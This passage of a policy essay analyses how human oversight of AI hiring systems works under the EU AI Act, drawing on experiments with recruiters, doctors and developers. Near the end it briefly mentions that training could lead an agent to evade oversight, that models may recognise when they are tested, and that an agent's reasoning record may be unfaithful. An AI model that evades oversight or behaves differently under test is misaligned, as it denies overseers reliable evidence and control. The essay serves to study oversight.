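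Suppose 50 of the model's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the recruiter overrides 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. She corrects 30 errors but introduces about 48, so the total number rises from 50 to about 68.

The condition also means that the ratio d/f must exceed (1−p)/p, which grows quickly as the model improves.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | d/f must exceed | If she overrides 60% of wrong ones, she must override fewer than this share of right ones |
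|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 15% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.6% |

More than half of her overrides have to be correct, but in the example only 30 of 77.5 are, or 39%. An employer that counts only the mistakes she catches would never notice the problem.

If her mistakes are unrelated to the model's and she overrides it whenever they disagree, d is her own accuracy and f is her own error rate. The condition then holds only if she is more accurate than the model. A less accurate recruiter can still improve the results, but she has to choose well when to override the model.

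### Weighing errors by harm

Article 14 aims to reduce risks to people rather than maximise average accuracy, so human review that lowers accuracy could still serve that aim if the errors it removes are worse than the ones it adds.

Suppose the model rejects 800 of the 1,000 applicants, 40 of them wrongly, and recommends the other 200, 10 of them wrongly. The recruiter again overrides 60% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones.

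| | Model alone | After her review |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants rejected | 40 | 25.5 |
| Unsuitable applicants invited | 10 | 42 |
| All errors | 50 | 67.5 |

Her review prevents 14.5 wrongful rejections but adds 32 pointless interviews. It reduces the overall harm if a wrongful rejection is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a pointless interview. That seems easy to accept when the interview wastes an hour and the rejection may be discriminatory. But she also invites about 247 people instead of 200. If the employer has only 200 interview slots, the unsuitable applicants she adds will take places from others, some of them suitable.

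Even a recruiter who reduces the number of wrongful rejections could discriminate if she mostly overrides rejections of people like herself.

### Professionals with a discriminatory system

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, in which 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they picked people who had added more sums correctly or repaid more.

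About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The screen showed how each characteristic affected the grade. The researchers also told those using the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either system. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system it turned into discrimination against women. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce nationality bias. Because everyone who used the generic system got the warning, we can't tell from this experiment whether the warning had any effect, but it clearly didn't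 prevent the discrimination.

However, the professionals often overrode the system. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the results to algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust automated advice, and not to automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation. Their overrides did not remove the system's discrimination.

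EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team, concluded from the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 13 participants and found that the participants put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and wanted more guidance on when to override a recommendation. The experiment may understate what experienced recruiters can do, because a profile with six characteristics gives them little to work with and adding up numbers takes little skill.

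*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found much more deference. The researchers asked 528 people from a US online panel to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. Without AI recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates.

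When a simulated AI system recommended only the white candidates for a high-status job, participants favoured white candidates about 90% of the time. They favoured non-white candidates about as often when the system recommended only them. When the system had a milder bias modelled on real systems, participants' choices closely matched its recommendations. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices in some conditions.

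Most of these participants were not professional recruiters. Because the candidates were equally good, participants lost nothing by following the system and could reasonably have used it to break ties. But an employer with 200 qualified applicants and 40 interview slots also has to break ties, and a biased model can do a lot of harm there without recommending anyone unqualified.

### When the system is more accurate

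*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI system did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's output.

On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI system was better than people, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the system alone. When people were better, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone.

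Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which the system was right 73% of the time on each.

| Task | People alone | System alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People added a net four errors per 100 cases on the hotel reviews and removed a net 17 per 100 on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system. If so, oversight works worst where a system's high capability makes it hardest to find a substitute for the overseer's own skill.

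These experiments are now old, and most measured accuracy or something similar, not harm. But trials with language models have found similar problems. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested American doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that they gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases, with or without a language model. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, but doctors with the model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

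*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks. But Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that a review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. It named algorithm aversion as one cause and said the effect was strongest among highly trained experts. It also warned that doctors who rely on AI may lose some of their skill, which would make them worse overseers later.

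Doctors can also trust a model too much. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

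A radiology experiment comes closer to measuring d. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions.

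That may overstate the problem in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately built up the radiologists' trust first. But a recruiter who has seen a model get 95% of cases right has also had plenty of time to build up trust.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation might help the recruiter notice a wrong recommendation, but it can also make that recommendation more convincing. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, explanations made no significant difference, and neither did showing people how confident the system was.

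The effect of an explanation seems to depend on how easily people can check it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance in some cases but reduced it when checking the output was easier than doing the whole task. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, also reports that people are more likely to defer to an output when it is hard to verify.

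In hiring, a recruiter can easily check the explanation "the CV shows fourteen months of customs experience, and the post requires three years" by looking at the dates and seeing whether the model missed a job. An explanation like "Her leadership profile is less convincing" takes much longer to check, and the recruiter may just accept it.

An explanation can give a true reason and still hide the real cause of a recommendation, such as a career break. A recruiter who checks that reason might become more confident in a biased recommendation than if she had seen no explanation.

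People may also need to find out afterwards whether the system was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people got explanations but no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both, the pair did better by 0.30, though the plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative.

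None of the papers randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so something else may explain the difference. Researchers reported in The Parliament Magazine that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations are least useful in jobs like the recruiter's, because she gets no feedback on the applicants she rejects and may wait a year for feedback on those the employer hires.

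### Whether training and warnings help

Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the necessary training, but training does not reliably stop people from accepting wrong advice. All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically, yet the planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented a larger drop.

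Job experience may help more than a course on AI. In the mammogram experiment, the very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 study of breast imaging, also found that more senior trainees were much less prone to automation bias, but it tested only 20 people. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that hiring experience protected their participants.

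The study also tested an exercise, similar to those in workplace bias training, that measures unconscious associations between race and status. When participants did it before screening résumés, they chose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes up to 13% more often. But none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, so the exercise needs more testing before anyone relies on it.

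The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. A warning that "the model can make mistakes" is not much use to the recruiter. She would learn more from "the model is wrong about 5% of the time overall, but about 20% of the time for people with foreign diplomas", because she would know where to look for errors. In those cases, the ratio she needs would fall from 19 to 4.

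Giving overseers more time could also help, though the evidence is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Time pressure did not make them abandon a correct judgement for wrong advice more often, but when they did, it made their estimates worse.

### How developers supervise software agents

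Most of these experiments lasted about an hour and specified exactly what people had to judge. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) instead interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025 about how they supervise AI agents that write software. Nearly all used agents several times a week.

The people overseeing the agents did much of their oversight before an agent began. They set limits on what it could do, for example by listing commands that would delete files, and agreed on a plan with it. They broke large tasks into small ones so that they could check each result. They rarely watched an agent work, and most never looked closely at its reasoning. When an agent went off course, some found it easier to stop it and start again than to correct it.

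The developers did most of their checking after the agent had written the code, which was hard because they had not written it themselves. If they asked the agent to fix a mistake, it might change other parts too, so they had to review everything again. Some still read every line of important code. Others took shortcuts, as a busy recruiter might.

| Developers' shortcut | A recruiter's equivalent | What she might miss |
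|---|---|---|
| Assume that the agent followed its plan | Assume that the model followed the employer's scoring scheme | A hidden penalty for a career break |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | Treat the vendor's accuracy figure as proof that a recommendation is correct | The 5% that are wrong |
| Skim the output and the agent's summary | Read the model's summary instead of the CV | A qualification that the summary leaves out |
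| Trust the agent in unfamiliar areas | Trust the model on foreign diplomas | Mistakes where the model is weakest |

The last shortcut is the most worrying, because people use it when they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer reviewed every line of a feature before releasing it in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

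Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is fair, since reading everything would use up much of the time an agent saves. But they did not measure how many errors the developers missed. The developers also mostly gave their agents small tasks, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

The developers had a big advantage over a recruiter, because a test may fail or a user may complain if their code doesn't work. A recruiter usually hears nothing more from a wrongly rejected applicant. The developers were also experts in their field with plenty of resources, so it would be surprising if an ordinary personnel department supervised its agents more thoroughly.

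### Where overseers can help

An overseer can improve on the decisions of a system that is generally more accurate than she is if she has information it lacks. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, studied lending decisions and found human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine are generally pessimistic about oversight, but they mention child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. Neither example shows how often overseers also reversed good advice.

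A recruiter can improve on the model's results without catching most of its mistakes if she is careful about which recommendations she overrides. Suppose the model rejects 100 applicants because it finds no nursing licence in their CVs. The recruiter looks them all up in the official register, finds that 12 do have a licence and should have an interview, and overrides only those 12 recommendations. The total number of mistakes falls from 50 to 38, although she has caught only 24% of the model's mistakes. In the first example, she caught 60% but made the results worse.

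Participants in the workshops run by Faas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about grading. They had better experiences when they used the system's known weaknesses to look for undeserved points, or concentrated on borderline grades, than when they checked everything. They also wanted a clear description of their role and a chance to discuss cases with other overseers. A recruiter could also check selectively, provided the vendor tells her where the model is weak.

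Another option is to have people decide before they see the model's recommendation. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this reduces over-reliance. Some over-reliance remains, however. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* recorded their own estimates first, and in 67 of 560 assessments they then switched to the system's side of a 25% threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38.

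An employer could go further and combine independent judgements by a fixed rule, so nobody has to decide when to trust the model. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes.

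Human oversight can work even when every overseer is less accurate than the model. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time, each recruiter is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The employer overrides the model only if every recruiter, judging separately, disagrees with it.

| Recruiters who must all disagree | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes added | Total per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
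| One | 40 | 190 | 200 |
| Two | 32 | 38 | 56 |
| Three | 25.6 | 7.6 | 32 |

Two recruiters would still make the results slightly worse, but three would prevent more than a third of the mistakes. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because recruiters tend to make the same mistakes as each other and perhaps as a model trained on past hiring decisions. If three recruiters each spent five minutes on every application, 1,000 applications a month would also take 250 hours. An employer could save time by asking for three opinions only on borderline cases.

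The employer should measure how well its human oversight works, whatever design it chooses. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, calls human review weak evidence of safety unless reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system. It recommends measuring how often reviewers correct the system, how serious the remaining errors are, and whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups of applicants than for others.

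To do this, the employer could mix test applications into the recruiter's normal work, with recommendations that a panel of experienced colleagues has already judged right or wrong. If she overrides 12 of 20 wrong recommendations (60%) and 10 of 200 right ones (5%), her review probably adds more mistakes than it removes whenever the model is wrong less than about 8% of the time. The employer could then show her which test applications she got wrong, to give her some of the feedback that her job normally lacks.

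## Whether checks on the whole system can replace review of single outputs

Test applications show how well a recruiter catches mistakes visible in a single file. They help less when a model penalises career breaks, because each rejection may look reasonable and the pattern appears only across many applicants. System-level oversight, in which people check a system's design, tests and pattern of results instead of each output, can catch such faults. People can do much of this without following the system's reasoning. If the AI Act accepts these checks as human oversight, it matters much less that the recruiter cannot follow the model.

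### What Article 14 allows

The best legal basis for system-level oversight is Article 14(3), which requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of ...". It does not require a person to read each output. For a system that handles 1,000 applications, an employer could argue that a monthly comparison of results is more suitable than a hurried look at each application. Article 14(5) supports this argument, because it requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification.

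Other parts of Article 14 limit the argument. Under Article 14(1), people must be able to oversee the system while it is in use, so tests before release are not enough. Under Article 14(4)(d), overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation". So the employer may not have to review every recommendation, but an overseer must be able to reverse any of them.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), is stricter in its non-binding guide to Article 14. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many. It advises against leaving oversight until after the system has acted, because harm to people's fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. In one example, a system proposes how much financial aid a family should get, and an official has to validate each proposal.

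That is a good reason to have somebody approve rejections before the employer sends them, but the approval may be a weak check. A recruiter who reviews every recommendation and confirms 98 of every 100 may still miss that the system penalizes career breaks.

An employer can combine both kinds of check. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which 20 researchers wrote after a 2025 seminar in Germany, divides oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, someone corrects single outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, someone monitors the results over days or weeks and can have the system redesigned or retrained. In the compliance layer, someone checks that the organisation meets its legal and contractual duties.

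The researchers apply this to a system that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0% to 100%. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. The hiring manager gets a warning about poor sound or a high error rate in the transcript, and can then ignore the score. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups, a compliance officer decides whether a shift is a fairness problem, and either can stop the scoring.

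The hiring manager can act on the warning without knowing how the model scores anyone, because the fault is in the recording. The three roles also have to be clear. When the researchers wrote down who did what in this example, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

### A gap that no single file shows

Suppose 500 people under 50 and 500 people aged 50 or over apply in one month. The employer advances 150 of the younger applicants (30%) and 120 of the older ones (24%). Overall, 27% advance, so the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is:

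√(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.028

The gap of 0.06 is about 2.1 standard errors. If both groups had the same chance of advancing, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about 3% of months. A recruiter who read all 380 rejections of older applicants might find a plausible reason in every one.

The gap does not prove discrimination. Suppose the job requires a software certificate, which 60% of the younger applicants and 48% of the older ones have. If half of the certificate holders in each group advance, the rates will be 30% and 24%. The employer would then have to ask whether the job really needs the certificate. Chance can also mislead an employer that makes many comparisons. If it compares ten pairs of groups every month and investigates any gap above two standard errors, it will get at least one false alarm in more than a third of months even if the system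 is fair, assuming the comparisons are independent.

Small employers, by contrast, have too few applicants to detect such a gap quickly. With 50 applicants a month in each group, the same rates produce a gap of only 0.7 standard errors, and the employer would need ten months of results to reach 2.1. A vendor could reach 2.1 in one month by combining the results of ten such employers, provided it compared applicants for similar jobs.

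Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, also recommend pooling results across tasks. They imagine a hospital that uses a language model to summarise hospital stays, draft appointment notes and write discharge instructions. Each task has too few omissions to show a pattern, but the pooled results show that the model leaves things out when the input is too long. The hospital can fix this by shortening the input first. A similar fault could explain the gap in hiring, since people over 50 often have longer CVs.

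The employer also has to know which group each applicant belongs to. Age is usually easy to work out from a CV, but ethnic origin is much harder because applicants rarely state it and data protection law restricts its use.

### What the totals do for one rejected applicant

If the older applicants had advanced at the same rate as the younger ones, 150 of them would have gone through instead of 120. The gap kept about 30 people from getting an interview, roughly one in 13 of the 380 whom the employer rejected, but the totals can't be used to identify them.

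This is a serious problem for Article 86, which entitles each person to an explanation of the decision about her. The 58-year-old applicant wants to know whether her age counted against her. The employer can tell her that older applicants advanced less often that month, and she might use this in a discrimination claim, but it does not explain why she was rejected. A report showing no gap would not answer her question either, since the model could have treated her unfairly even if it treated her age group well on average. AESIA does not treat general monitoring as a substitute for individual explanations. In its aid example, it expects the system to be able to provide families with the reasons it refused them and the circumstances in which it would have accepted them.

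The totals are more useful to her if the employer reopens the files because of them. Rereading the 380 rejected applications at five minutes each would take about 32 hours. The employer could also rerun every application with the signs of age changed and first review those where the recommendation changes. She would then get a new decision and an explanation about her own application.

Article 86 does not require the employer to reconsider people who have not asked for an explanation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also describes longer-term oversight mainly as a way to prevent future harm. If the employer corrects the model in February but does not review January's rejections, the check protects later applicants but not the people whose rejections revealed the fault.

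An employer might also prefer not to check, because a record of the gap could help somebody sue the employer. The provider can make the check harder to avoid by including a monthly comparison in its instructions for use, which deployers must follow.

### Setting limits before the system acts

A comparison at the end of the month comes too late if an agent has already emailed the rejections. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that people can control agents in real time either. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that people do more of the oversight before the agent starts.

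The person in charge writes a "normative agenda". It sets out what the agent should achieve, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand over to a person. For example, an employer might tell a hiring agent to find 40 people to interview, and allow it to book interviews but not send rejections. The agenda might also say that the agent should not count time spent caring for a child against anyone, and that it must call the recruiter if it cannot match a foreign qualification or if one group's success rate falls five points below another's.

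The agent then works within these limits. Afterwards, the person compares what it did with the agenda and revises the agenda for the next round. Baum and colleagues give the example of a researcher whose agent manages her correspondence. It declines meetings, each time for a good reason, such as a clash with an earlier appointment. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The researcher sees this only when she looks at the whole week, and then realises she never told the agent how much supervising students matters to her.

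The paper sets three requirements for the technology and links them to the abilities in Article 14(4).

| Requirement | What it would mean for a hiring agent | Ability in Article 14(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectability | The employer can compare the agent's actions with the agenda, one by one and as a pattern | (a) Understand and monitor the system |
| Articulability | The agenda can contain reasons and exceptions as well as fixed rules | (c) Correctly interpret the output |
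| Modifiability, together with technical limits on the agent | Changes take effect quickly, and tripwires bring in a person | (d) Override the output and (e) stop the system |

The link to point (a) is convincing, because the employer can see much of what an agent does from its logs without knowing its reasoning. For example, the logs can show whether the agent sent a rejection or how many older applicants it advanced. The link to point (c) is weaker. The recruiter can check a written agenda for what the agent should have considered, but she has to rely on the agent's own record to learn what it did consider, and that record may be unfaithful.

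Baum and colleagues do not link any requirement to point (b), awareness of automation bias. That bias would remain a problem, since someone who finds nothing wrong in twenty weekly reports may only skim the next one. Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that agendas and inspection records can turn into "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator without changing what the system does.

They intend this approach to complement intervention while the agent is running, and do not think current agents meet its requirements. They conclude that if effective oversight of a high-risk agent depends on those requirements, organisations should wait before using it. They leave open whether using it anyway would breach Article 14, because that depends on the risks, the agent's autonomy and the context of use. They also leave open whether writing an agenda could change a system so much that the deployer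 becomes its provider.

The account does not fully fit an employer, because it covers one person who supervises one or more agents. Baum and colleagues exclude cases where an institution is in charge or several people share the task. In a company, the personnel director might write the agenda, an engineer might turn it into settings and a recruiter might inspect the results.

Their view of responsibility is still useful for Article 86. They argue that the person in charge owes an answer to anyone the agent harms, even if she did nothing wrong and nobody can reconstruct what the agent considered. This is a moral duty, but it matches the wording of Article 86, which has no exception for systems that nobody can explain. The answer might be an apology and a new decision made by a person.

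Software can enforce some of the limits while the agent works. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a program outside the agent that uses everything the agent has done so far to estimate the probability that its next step would break a rule. This matters when individually harmless steps combine into a harmful sequence. For example, a hiring agent might be allowed to rank applicants and to read their requests for wheelchair access so that it can book suitable rooms. Ranking an applicant after reading her request could be unlawful, and nobody could tell from either step alone.

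Kaptein and colleagues regard human approval as a step the program can call for, but they doubt that people can meaningfully approve every action, because there may be too many requests and the breach may already have happened by the time the agent requests approval. Their conceptual paper reports no experiments, and at least two of its three authors work for a company called Kyvvu. An employer would first need to know everything its agent can do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* identifies the provider's basic compliance task as a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

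### How anyone could certify that oversight works

The Act requires effective oversight but sets no threshold for what counts as effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with tests of real overseers.

An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the system has a stop button, that the recruiter has had training and that somebody has told her about automation bias. These checks are easy to do, but the recruiter could meet every item and still miss most of the model's mistakes. Langer and colleagues add that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can argue afterwards that it chose the best one possible.

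In a test, overseers would work with the system for a set time while researchers measured how many bad outputs they caught and how accurately they intervened. Researchers could also compare designs, such as two kinds of explanation, to see which helps more. Such tests need people who can run experiments, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the tests, since a new model or a new recruiter could change the result.

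Small tests give only rough estimates of how often a recruiter catches mistakes. If she catches 12 of 20 planted mistakes, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. To estimate it to within five percentage points, the employer would need about 370 planted mistakes. A small firm could not run a test that size for each recruiter, but a vendor with many customers could test its design on a large group of recruiters and leave each employer to run a shorter check.

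AESIA recommends a version of such a test. The provider would build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer would use it before launch and in training to see whether its staff notice them. AESIA wants to keep this mode out of live use because a planted error could lead to a real one. That is sensible for insulin doses, another of its examples. In hiring, an employer can avoid the danger by mixing applications from fictitious applicants into the recruiter's normal work. This would probably also make the test more realistic, since people who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

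Neither a checklist nor a test settles what counts as a mistake. Langer and colleagues point out that a system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once. A panel can agree that an applicant lacks a licence, but it may not agree whether the 24% success rate for older applicants is fair. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by testing overseers when a checklist gives no clear result. For hiring, it would make more sense to require at least one test of overseers before a vendor sells the system, because the vendor assesses its own compliance and has a strong incentive to find that its checklist gives a clear result.

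### The standard that is still a draft

A harmonised standard could give providers something firmer to test against. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the working draft prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight in January 2026. In March, Serbia's standards institute registered a separate Part 3 on transparency and human oversight (ISS, 2026). The version of Part 1 that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent out for comment in May covers only logging (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

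The draft standard prEN 18229-3 now covers human oversight. DIN published the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August, and the public could comment until 7 October. Companies that follow AESIA's guide of December 2025 should note that it still refers them to Part 1.

The draft contains requirements and guidance for any sector, but DIN describes it as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It may therefore help a vendor design a system that people can oversee, but it may not tell an employer how to choose or test its recruiters. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance on human oversight. DIN opened it for comment until February 2026 (*Information technology*, 2025). Following this guidance would not by itself create a presumption that a system complies with the Act.

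CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the AI Act standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group to finish the six most delayed drafts. After publication, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will review each standard before the Official Journal can list it and the presumption of compliance takes effect. This schedule leaves about a year for review and listing before Article 14 applies in December 2027. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a report in which The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, expected that the standards would not fully address the risks from agents.

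### AI tools that help overseers

An employer could use a second model to select which recommendations the recruiter should check. Kellogg and colleagues propose this for hospitals, where one model would screen another's outputs often and cheaply, and people would review the cases it flagged.

Suppose the hiring model gets 50 of 1,000 recommendations wrong. A second model flags 30 of the wrong recommendations and 95 of the correct ones. The recruiter now checks 125 files, which takes about ten hours instead of 83. Of the recommendations in these files, 24% are wrong, compared with 5% overall, so she can override more freely without adding more mistakes than she removes. If she again overrides 60% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, the number of mistakes falls from 50 to about 37. When she checked all 1,000 files at those rates, it rose to about 68.

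This works only if the second model flags the first one's mistakes. Suppose both are biased against career breaks, so that the second flags only ten of the 50 wrong recommendations, along with the same 95 correct ones. The total then falls only to about 49, and the other 40 mistakes reach applicants unreviewed. Kellogg and colleagues therefore want people to validate the screening model too, and to keep checking it for each task. The employer could have the recruiter read a random sample of the recommendations that the screening model did not flag.

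Simpler tools may be more dependable. In the interview example, the warning about poor sound does not require a second model to judge the applicant. A hiring system could likewise warn the recruiter that it processed only part of a CV or did not recognise a college.

### Duties on the developers of the most capable models

The Act also places duties on the companies that make the underlying models, and the strictest apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, these are models whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations, or that the European Commission has designated as such.

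Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. These duties have applied since August 2025, more than two years before employers must assign someone to oversee a hiring system.

Developers can look for dangers that an employer cannot find. For example, *AI Agents Under EU Law* mentions the risk that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results, could lead an agent to evade oversight. An employer that rents the model cannot examine its training or run many experiments on it. However, models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them, so good test results are weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

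These duties would not replace the employer's own checks even if the tests were perfect. Discrimination in hiring is not among the systemic risks that necessarily trigger the stricter duties, and a hiring product may run on a smaller model that they do not cover. The developer also tests the model without the vendor's prompts, the employer's job description or the employer's applicants. The developer could meet every duty in Article 55 and still supply a model that marks down the 58-year-old for her age when it is given one vendor's instructions, so somebody with access to the employer's applications has to check for that.
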